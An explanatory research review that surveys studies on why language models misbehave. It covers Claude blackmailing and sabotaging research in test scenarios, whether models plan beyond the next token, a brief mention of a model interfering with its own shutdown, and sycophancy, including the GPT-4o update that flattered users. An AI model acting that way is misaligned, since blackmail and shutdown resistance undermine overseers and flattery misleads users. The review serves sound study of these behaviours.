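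| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering text about AI out of the pretraining data considerably reduced bad choices, which suggests that such text affects how a model expects an AI to act. But the filter targeted AI discussion in general as well as stories about evil machines, and flagged 9.3% of the data, so we can't attribute the improvement to removing those stories in particular.

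Adding bad-AI documents is a more specific test, and it had a small effect. Bad choices rose by six percentage points in the situations that the documents covered and not at all in the others. Random guessing between two options would produce 50% bad choices, so even this model had no real preference for behaving badly. After identical post-training, this model made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. But some versions that received the bad-AI documents only late in training stayed worse after post-training. Tice and colleagues could train each version only once, so they can't say how much two identical runs would have differed by chance.

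In *Teaching Claude Why*, the Anthropic study behind the headline, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Other training, such as practice at technical tasks, might have caused it as a side effect. Or safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, might not have prepared Claude to act on its own with tools, so that it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the last explanation is largely right.

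In one experiment, researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario that tempted it to sabotage research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI was not called Claude. This suggests that safety training had become partly tied to the name, but it doesn't show where the bad behavior came from. A model could learn about blackmail, for example, from stories about robots, or from thrillers and news reports about people.

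They also trained a base model on new stories about AIs that behave well, which significantly reduced bad behavior even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set of documents, combining such stories with discussions of Anthropic's principles for Claude, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. However, a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Good stories should help whether evil-AI stories caused the problem or Claude had simply never learned what to do in such situations, so the likelihood ratio between these theories is close to 1.

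Other remedies worked without any stories. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which it advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas reduced bad behavior from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three kinds of test. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises also helped, although Claude never needed the tools. Because many kinds of lesson could fill a gap in safety training, this variety supports that explanation, but it doesn't particularly support the idea that science fiction caused the behavior.

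The evidence against the other two explanations is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues note that behavior kept improving during further reinforcement learning, which suggests that the rewards weren't encouraging blackmail. But that training used only exercises designed to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about the side effects of training on technical tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter. In their first story experiment, the comparison model had no story training, so the benefit could have come from the good AIs in the stories, from ethical reasoning in general or from something else in the text. Training the comparison model on equally thoughtful stories about humans would help separate these possibilities. A test of the science fiction theory itself would have to replace the stories about evil AI in the pretraining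 data with other fiction and leave the rest of the text about AI in place.

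## Do language models look only one word ahead?

Some explanations of odd behavior are based on the pretraining task rather than the training text. Because a model learns by predicting the next token, people often infer that it doesn't plan beyond that token. This theory is called myopia. The hedging account of the em dash similarly assumes that a model picks the dash before determining what will follow.

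People use the word "myopia" for three different claims:

- Training scores the model only on how well it predicts the next token.
- While producing one token, the model computes nothing for the sake of later ones.
- The model pursues no outcome beyond its current output.

These claims answer the training question, the computation question and the aim question, so one can be true while the others are false.

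### How later errors shape earlier computation

The claim about training is true of pretraining, but the claim about computation doesn't follow from it. A language model computes separate activations at each position in the text and uses them to predict the next token. It also stores them, and a part of the model called attention makes them available at later positions. The activations at the word "carrot" therefore help predict the next word, and they can also help predict a word twenty tokens later.

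Training measures the model's error, or loss, at every position and adds up the results. It then computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the total. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a double sum:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ (effect of the weights used at position i on the loss at position j)

The gradient terms where j equals i improve each position's prediction of its own next token. The terms where j is greater than i change the computation at one position to improve predictions at later positions. A text with 64 positions has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second. The same-position part of the gradient was still larger throughout training when Wu and colleagues measured both parts in Pythia-410M, a small open model.

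Pretraining therefore puts some pressure on a model to prepare for later tokens. Whether models do so is a question for experiments.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers had already partly predicted later tokens from the activations at a single position, using probes, which are simple programs trained to read particular information out of activations. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes information because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. For example, activations that represent "this is a dessert recipe" help to predict both the next word and "sugar" two lines later. A probe is about equally likely to succeed under either explanation.

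To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained models without the gradient terms that link each position to losses at later positions, a method they call myopic training. The resulting model can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations for later use. It should perform about as well as an ordinary model if breadcrumbs are enough, and worse if pre-caching matters.

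The researchers first tried a task designed to require preparation. Each position contained a random number x and a switch. The model had to output x when the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers when it was on. A two-layer model can produce this sum by computing one sine at each position and later adding ten stored results. Without stored results, it must compute ten sines at once, which is much harder.

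| How often the switch was on | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little. When the switch was on only 1% of the time, any given sine had a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary model still learned to compute it in advance.

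This experiment shows that such models can learn to pre-cache, but not that pre-caching helps much with ordinary language. To test that, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, from scratch on web text, once with ordinary training and once with myopic training. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40. A version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. Reading earlier positions therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94% of that benefit from breadcrumbs alone. The remaining gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability than the ordinary model did.

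Another version took its earlier activations from the ordinary GPT-2, so it could use each new computation only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

The gap between ordinary and myopic models grew with size in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. This evidence is weaker, because Wu and colleagues had too little data to train the larger models from scratch. They instead trained finished models further, so the myopic versions had to replace whatever pre-caching the originals had learned. The gap may have grown partly because this adjustment was harder for larger models. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which is too short to reveal preparation over several pages.

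A multiplication test shows more clearly what pre-caching can do. Wu and colleagues wrote the numbers with their last digits first and padded them with zeros. Predicting another padding zero takes almost no work, so a model could use those positions to start on the product. With more padding, the ordinary model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%.

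A feature that is useless for predicting the next token may not result from pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) considers another explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature where it helps, it may also compute that feature where it doesn't. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, so the study trains a model with one set of weights before a chosen position and another set after it.

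### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Preparation that matters in only a few places can have little effect on the average loss. Rhyming verse is one such place, because a line has to make sense and end on a word that rhymes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

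The model could have improvised, writing most of the line and then finding a word that fit, or it could have planned. If it planned, "rabbit" was represented in its activations before the line began and influenced the words leading up to it. The finished couplet doesn't show which method the model used. The researchers expected improvisation and, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

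The researchers used a second program that approximates the model's computation with 30 million features, many of which are active for one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. This was only a correlation, so the researchers changed the features and had the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they instead added a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

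When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one position at a time, the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line, which set up the comparison with a rabbit. A change at the line break would have been unlikely to alter both the ending and the words leading to it if the model had been improvising, so this is strong evidence that the model planned this couplet.

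How often Claude plans is less certain. When researchers injected a word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This measures how often the model follows an injected plan, not how often it forms its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or they may have missed the relevant features. They also say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are among the successes.

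### Do other models plan their rhymes?

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same couplet to a small model, Gemma-2-2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but the study found no evidence of planning and suggests that the model improvised.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that planning is universal in models with a billion or more weights. They tested 23 open models with steering vectors computed from lines with different rhymes. Adding such a vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model.

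The steering result alone doesn't support the claim that the model plans its rhymes. A model could ignore the rhyme until the end of its own line and only then read the last word of the line before. The vector makes that word resemble one with a different rhyme, so the ending would change whether or not the model planned it.

In their other, more informative test, they took a second line that a model had written, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have helped set it up. Topic might explain part of this, since a couplet about the night is likely to contain both "night" and "light". But lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme favored that rhyme about as strongly, which is harder to explain by topic. The test doesn't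 show how early in the line the models began preparing the rhyme.

#### Information that a model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use the rhyme information at the line break. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could predict the upcoming rhyme from the activations there. But *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a probe may find a future option in the activations because the model has worked out that option's consequences, because the activations describe the present situation, or because the probe itself learned to reconstruct the option.

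Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While the model wrote the line after the "fright" line, they inserted activations from the "fear" line at one position, and counted how often the model's line rhymed with "fear".

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
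|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the information at the line break. Patching there produced the new rhyme 67% of the time in that model, but at most 7% of the time in the 10 others tested. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of lines, but the difference is large. In Gemma 3 27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the model's layers. Five attention heads, which are units that carry information between positions, account for most of the transfer. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

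*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the effect in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, while the poem's rhyme stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "Around" was the injected word.

Jacopin injected only features that directly raise the probability of a word, so he might have missed a plan stored in another form. To check, he also patched all the activations at the line break, which doesn't depend on choosing features. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", because Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger.

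These failures show that most of the models don't store a usable plan at the line break. The models could still store a plan at the last word of the first line, or form one partway through the second. To find out whether a model plans at all, researchers also have to check whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it.

### Preparing a few words ahead

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, even though its later numbers are predictable.

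Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant", so it has to anticipate the noun to choose the article. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a", while the 14-billion version got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Switching off features related to "accountant" and other expected nouns made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening those features in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely.

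In another test, models had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out how many dogs remained, but they didn't do so in time to choose the verb, and produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

Couplets gave a more negative result. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line led the larger Qwen models to use the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. Near the end of the second line, the models usually retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. In a minority of cases, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active in the 14-billion-parameter model just before it wrote "in the night". Preparing a word such a short phrase ahead could also explain some of the effect that Maar and colleagues found when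 they removed the last word.

Researchers have found less evidence of preparation in ordinary prose. Ma and Rui's probes could predict the next few tokens of general text, but at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. A more powerful probe might find more. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes on chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before answering. It looked for early signs of the final answer and of the reasoning's length, and found that models mostly proceed in small steps without a precise overall plan. This result, too, shows only what probes can detect, since it doesn't come from changing the activations and observing the effect.

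### What reinforcement learning changes

Planning the end of a line concerns only the text the model is writing. Whether a model also pursues outcomes beyond its output depends partly on what its training favors. In pretraining, the text is fixed, so the model's prediction at one position can't change the tokens that follow. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls such training consequence-blind but argues that the resulting models do think about the future.

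Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model writes the text itself and the reward depends on the finished result. Suppose that 90% of the worked problems in the pretraining text give an answer immediately and 10% check the units first, and that the model is right 40% of the time when it answers immediately and 70% of the time when it checks. Pretraining teaches it to check 10% of the time, because that matches the text, and it gets 43% of the problems right. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers pushes it toward checking every time, which would raise its score to 70%. This training favors the words that begin a check because they make a correct answer more likely later.

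On long tasks, the reward can come much later. A coding agent may read files, edit them and run programs for hundreds of steps before a final test determines its reward. Training then makes the actions that led to success more likely, so the consequence-blind description no longer applies. janus notes that the description also fails when models train on text written by AI, as OpenAI's did in the goblin case.

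Training that favors an outcome doesn't necessarily produce a model that represents the outcome and works toward it. The model in the example might check units out of habit. To find out, researchers can use the test described earlier, which is to block the usual route to a result and see whether the model finds another. The same test matters when a model interferes with its own shutdown.

Reinforcement learning may also encourage planning inside the activations. Hanna and Ameisen point out that choosing "a" too soon does little harm in pretraining, because the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway. Planning is more useful when a model has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does in reinforcement learning. Maar and colleagues found that post-trained models generally scored higher than base models on their measures of planning. But the post-trained models also rhymed better, and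 the study didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A better experiment would be to train one copy of a model with reinforcement learning on long tasks and another on fixed examples of the same tasks, then use activation patching to compare them.

Myopia describes how pretraining scores a model and, roughly, how small models process ordinary text. It isn't a general rule about how models compute, since even GPT-2 can learn to prepare for later tokens when a task requires it. Researchers also can't use it to rule out that an assistant is working toward a distant result, because an assistant trained on long tasks may have learned from rewards that came hundreds of steps after the actions that earned them.

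## Why do models agree with their users too much?

Rewards are also the usual explanation for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or praising users more than the facts warrant. A sycophantic model may adopt a user's wrong answer, drop its own right answer when the user objects, or call a weak business plan brilliant. The explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and RLHF then makes such answers more common. There is evidence for this, but since 2022 researchers have had to correct their beliefs about the role of RLHF, which models are sycophantic, and whether sycophancy is a single habit.

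### Agreement without RLHF

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published tests in which a user gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two answers. Larger models more often chose the answer that matched the user's opinion. People have since described the study as evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy. For example, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites it as demonstrating that RLHF can amplify sycophancy.

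In the original data, models were about equally sycophantic however much RLHF they had received, including none. Perez and colleagues thought this was perhaps to be expected because web text contains many discussions among people who share the same views. The retelling was therefore wrong to say that RLHF created the sycophancy in these models, although RLHF did fail to remove it.

In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist doubted that base models in general are sycophantic. A base model predicts text, and nothing in the test prompts indicates whether the assistant shares the user's opinion, so a good predictor should not strongly favor either answer. On Anthropic's questions about language research, OpenAI's base model davinci gave the user's side an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% would be neutral. Larger base models were no more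 sycophantic than smaller ones, but two post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

Perez suggested that the results differed because nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Anthropic had counted how often that answer was the more probable one. A model that always gave the agreeing answer a probability of 55% would score 55% on the first measure and 100% on the second. But when nostalgebraist switched to Anthropic's measure, the results were similar to the earlier ones. A reader then noticed that Anthropic's prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding these words raised davinci's score only to 56.7% and slightly lowered another base model's score. Another suggestion was that Anthropic's "zero RLHF" models had received some other training to act as assistants, but Perez said they hadn't.

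The remaining difference is in the models themselves, which had different pretraining text. Anthropic's result probably holds for its own models but not for base models in general, as tests on another company's models showed. OpenAI's models may be the exception, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found sycophancy in large base versions of Google's PaLM.

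### Do people reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined human feedback in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They described each pair by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, roughly as good as a reward model with 52 billion weights. Other things being equal, raters favored answers that matched the user's beliefs.

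This shows that the feedback rewards agreement, but not how much the reward changes a model. It also doesn't separate agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction in three datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

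Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, but their figures for Chatbot Arena don't fit that description. The margin there was 14.2 points when the user made a true factual claim and 23.4 points, the largest in their breakdown, when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. For the same kind of invalid claim, the margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. So whether people reward unwarranted agreement depends heavily on who is rating and what they are asked to do.

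A weak preference can also have a large effect. Leaving out ties, raters in Anthropic's data chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, or odds of 1.43 to 1. By the idealized formula applied earlier to "delve", training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by 1.43¹⁰, or about 35. This estimate is probably too high, because agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways, but it shows why a small margin doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause.

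How much training can amplify sycophancy also depends on the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the change in how often a model agrees with a false belief is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it agreed before. If training triples the odds of agreeing, a model that agreed half the time will now agree 75% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 3% of the time. RLHF with the same raters may therefore make one model considerably more sycophantic and barely affect another.

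Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of rewards directly. They trained a small Llama model using another language model as the judge. The judge's instructions either emphasized or played down a value such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, emphasizing the value had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. Rewards can thus cause sycophancy without any human rater, although the effect here was modest.

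### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback while adjusting the model's default personality.

The second explanation came on May 2, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding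 sycophancy in check".

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.08, so training would favor flattery even though neither signal has changed.

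The older version's replies were more balanced, so something in the update caused the excessive agreement, but it is less certain which part. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model with one change left out, which would test whether that change was responsible.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of those required before release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users' reactions to the old one, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well in this comparison whether it has become more useful or more flattering, so a good result does little to show which happened. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users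 who tried it liked it.

### Which stage of training adds sycophancy?

Companies rarely release copies of their models from each training stage, but some open projects do. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models on three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user argues against it. The second uses the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. The third checks whether a model giving personal advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their assumptions. Preference training here means any training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

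| Test and model | Base model | After sample conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answer, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answer, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares user's opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
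| Shares user's opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Shares user's opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Personal advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Personal advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the personal advice test, almost all of the increases came before preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that the models already had at least 92% of their later score when preference training began, and they conclude that it is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

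That last figure overstates the case, because a model with no tendency to agree would score 50% on the opinion test, not zero. In Tülu 3, preference training supplied 7.2 of the 21.4 points gained after pretraining, about a third. In OLMo 3, the largest rise on that test came from the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Those rewards don't depend on human preferences, so this rise needs a different explanation.

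Human preferences may also have influenced training earlier than the table suggests, because much of the sample conversation data came from other companies' finished models, which had already received preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMo 3. It reports that sycophancy emerges during preference training, when the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers started with the model as it was after training on sample conversations and tried six other preference-training methods. All six made it at least as sycophantic as the original method had. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a probe had linked to sycophancy made little difference, which suggests that the cause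 isn't a few obviously flattering examples.

Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different behaviors. Yao and colleagues tested 13 copies of models from various stages of training on multiple-choice questions, and distinguished between deferring to a claim included with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and giving up an answer after the user objected to it.

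Every base model tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a poor record. Post-training often made these differences larger but rarely changed their direction. Across ten comparisons between types of claim, base models and their post-trained versions agreed in 196 of 200 cases.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, base models mostly kept their correct answers. Finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The training stage responsible varied by model. Tülu 3 gave up answers most often after training on sample conversations and less often after preference training, while OLMo 2 gave them up more often after every stage.

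So earlier researchers who found sycophancy in base models and those who blamed post-training could both be right about the behavior they measured. The question is still partly open, because the base models in the study by Yang and colleagues abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers when challenged. Those challenges included arguments and citations, while the objection used by Yao and colleagues gave no reason. Base models' replies are also harder to grade. Testing the same models with both kinds of objection would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

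### Flattery or reasonable deference?

A model is sometimes right to change its answer because of what a user says. Suppose a model answering a question with four options gives C a probability of 60% and B 20%, and the user says the answer is B. If users are right 70% of the time and otherwise choose each wrong option equally often, they are seven times as likely to say B when B is correct as when C is. The odds of B over C rise from 1/3 to 7/3, so the model should switch. If it had given C 97% and B 1%, the odds would rise only to 7/97, and it should keep its answer.

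*BASIL* (2025) points out that a model may be updating rationally when it switches its answer to match the user's. Counting only the switches that lower accuracy doesn't separate rational updates from excessive agreement, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. *Pander Score* (2026) avoids part of this problem by asking about matters where the user is very unlikely to know something the model doesn't.

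Yao and colleagues compared answers that a model had held more and less firmly. They measured two quantities:

gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer), before the suggestion

push = the amount by which the suggestion reduces the gap

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. In the example above, the user's claim multiplies the odds by seven in both cases, so the push is log 7, or about 1.9. The gap is 1.1 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, so the model switches only in the first. The share of changed answers can therefore be a misleading measure of the push. Post-training made the gap much larger, so models often changed fewer answers than their base models did, even though the push was just as large.

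Claims in the prompt pushed models toward the claimed answer by an amount that varied much less than the models' initial preference for their own answer, and models seldom gave up their firmest answers. Reasonable updating should look roughly like this, but the amount of deference was not always reasonable. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" provides no evidence for B, yet it had at least half as much effect as a professor's statement that the answer was B.

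In conversation, models often changed even their firmest answers. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered, finished models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had originally got right. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers. A model that was merely unsure should have kept most of those, so uncertainty cannot explain the result. Qwen2.5 was an exception, switching on only about a quarter of its firmest answers. These experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion weights and recorded only the letter they chose, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

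Comparing firmly and loosely held answers shows whether uncertainty explains a switch, but not whether the model switches to please someone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with two counterfactual edits on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The first edit kept a false claim the same but changed who made it. Apparently credible outside sources swayed the models far more than the user did, and the user swayed them somewhat more than a neutral third party did. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

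In the second edit, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. If the models were agreeing to win the user's approval, they should have agreed less when the user wouldn't see the reply. But the user's false belief influenced them about equally in both cases.

This is good evidence against the idea that the models deliberately tailor factual answers to whoever is watching. It is weaker evidence against training as the cause, because a model that learned to agree from approval-based rewards may do so by habit, even with no user to please. The models were also told in both conditions that only accuracy would affect their score, which could have suppressed any attempt to please.

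Reducing this kind of sycophancy can also make models less willing to accept correct information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad included questions where the model's first answer was wrong and the new claim was correct. Opus 5 seemed much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, partly because it was generally reluctant to change its answers. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but when the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, it still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. System prompts that warned models against sycophancy also made them less willing to follow trustworthy sources.

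The researchers found a similar connection inside two small open models. They took 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported giving in to users and set them to zero. The models then gave in less often, but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed, so general damage doesn't explain why the models accepted fewer corrections.

Models agree too much partly because of information they are given about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a description of the user immediately before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Conversations that revealed a different person's background also increased it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. The models' weights did not change, so a product that remembers its users could become more sycophantic without any new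 training.

### Is sycophancy one thing?

Experiments on activations suggest that the word "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly, and computed a steering vector for each behavior. In a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers and nearly unrelated by layer 25. The vector for praise differed from both in every layer.

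Adding the vector for agreement with false claims made the model agree with more false claims but barely changed its agreement with true ones. Subtracting the vector for agreement with true claims made it agree with fewer true claims but barely changed its agreement with false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agreement are separate, but a single agreement mechanism could have produced both results. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so a general increase in agreement could show up only on false claims, and a general decrease only on true ones.

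They also tried questions about common misconceptions, which are less open to this objection because the model had accepted false claims in about half of its replies. The effects were smaller, but each vector still changed its own kind of agreement at least 2.9 times as much as anything else. The evidence that praise is separate is stronger. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering praise changed how often the model praised users by an average of 39 percentage points, and changed no other behavior by more than about 8.

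Some models may also use different mechanisms for giving in to users on facts and on opinions. Baez and colleagues computed a separate vector for each behavior. In Gemma 3 12B, the two vectors had a similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and either vector worked on both behaviors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11, and each vector worked much better on the behavior it was computed for.

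Researchers had mistakenly treated sycophancy as a single behavior when looking for its cause, and corrected this by measuring and altering its parts separately. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad likewise found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual deference also support overly positive feedback or excessive validation. OpenAI's account of flattery in GPT-4o therefore does little to explain why a model gives up a correct answer in arithmetic, or vice versa.

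### The model that never had RLHF

In November 2022, a month before the study by Perez and colleagues, janus blamed RLHF for a different problem in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay that originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept producing nearly the same output where many outputs would have made sense. When janus asked whether bugs are real, the model repeatedly answered that there is no one answer, often giving its chosen tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favored 97, while the base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference.

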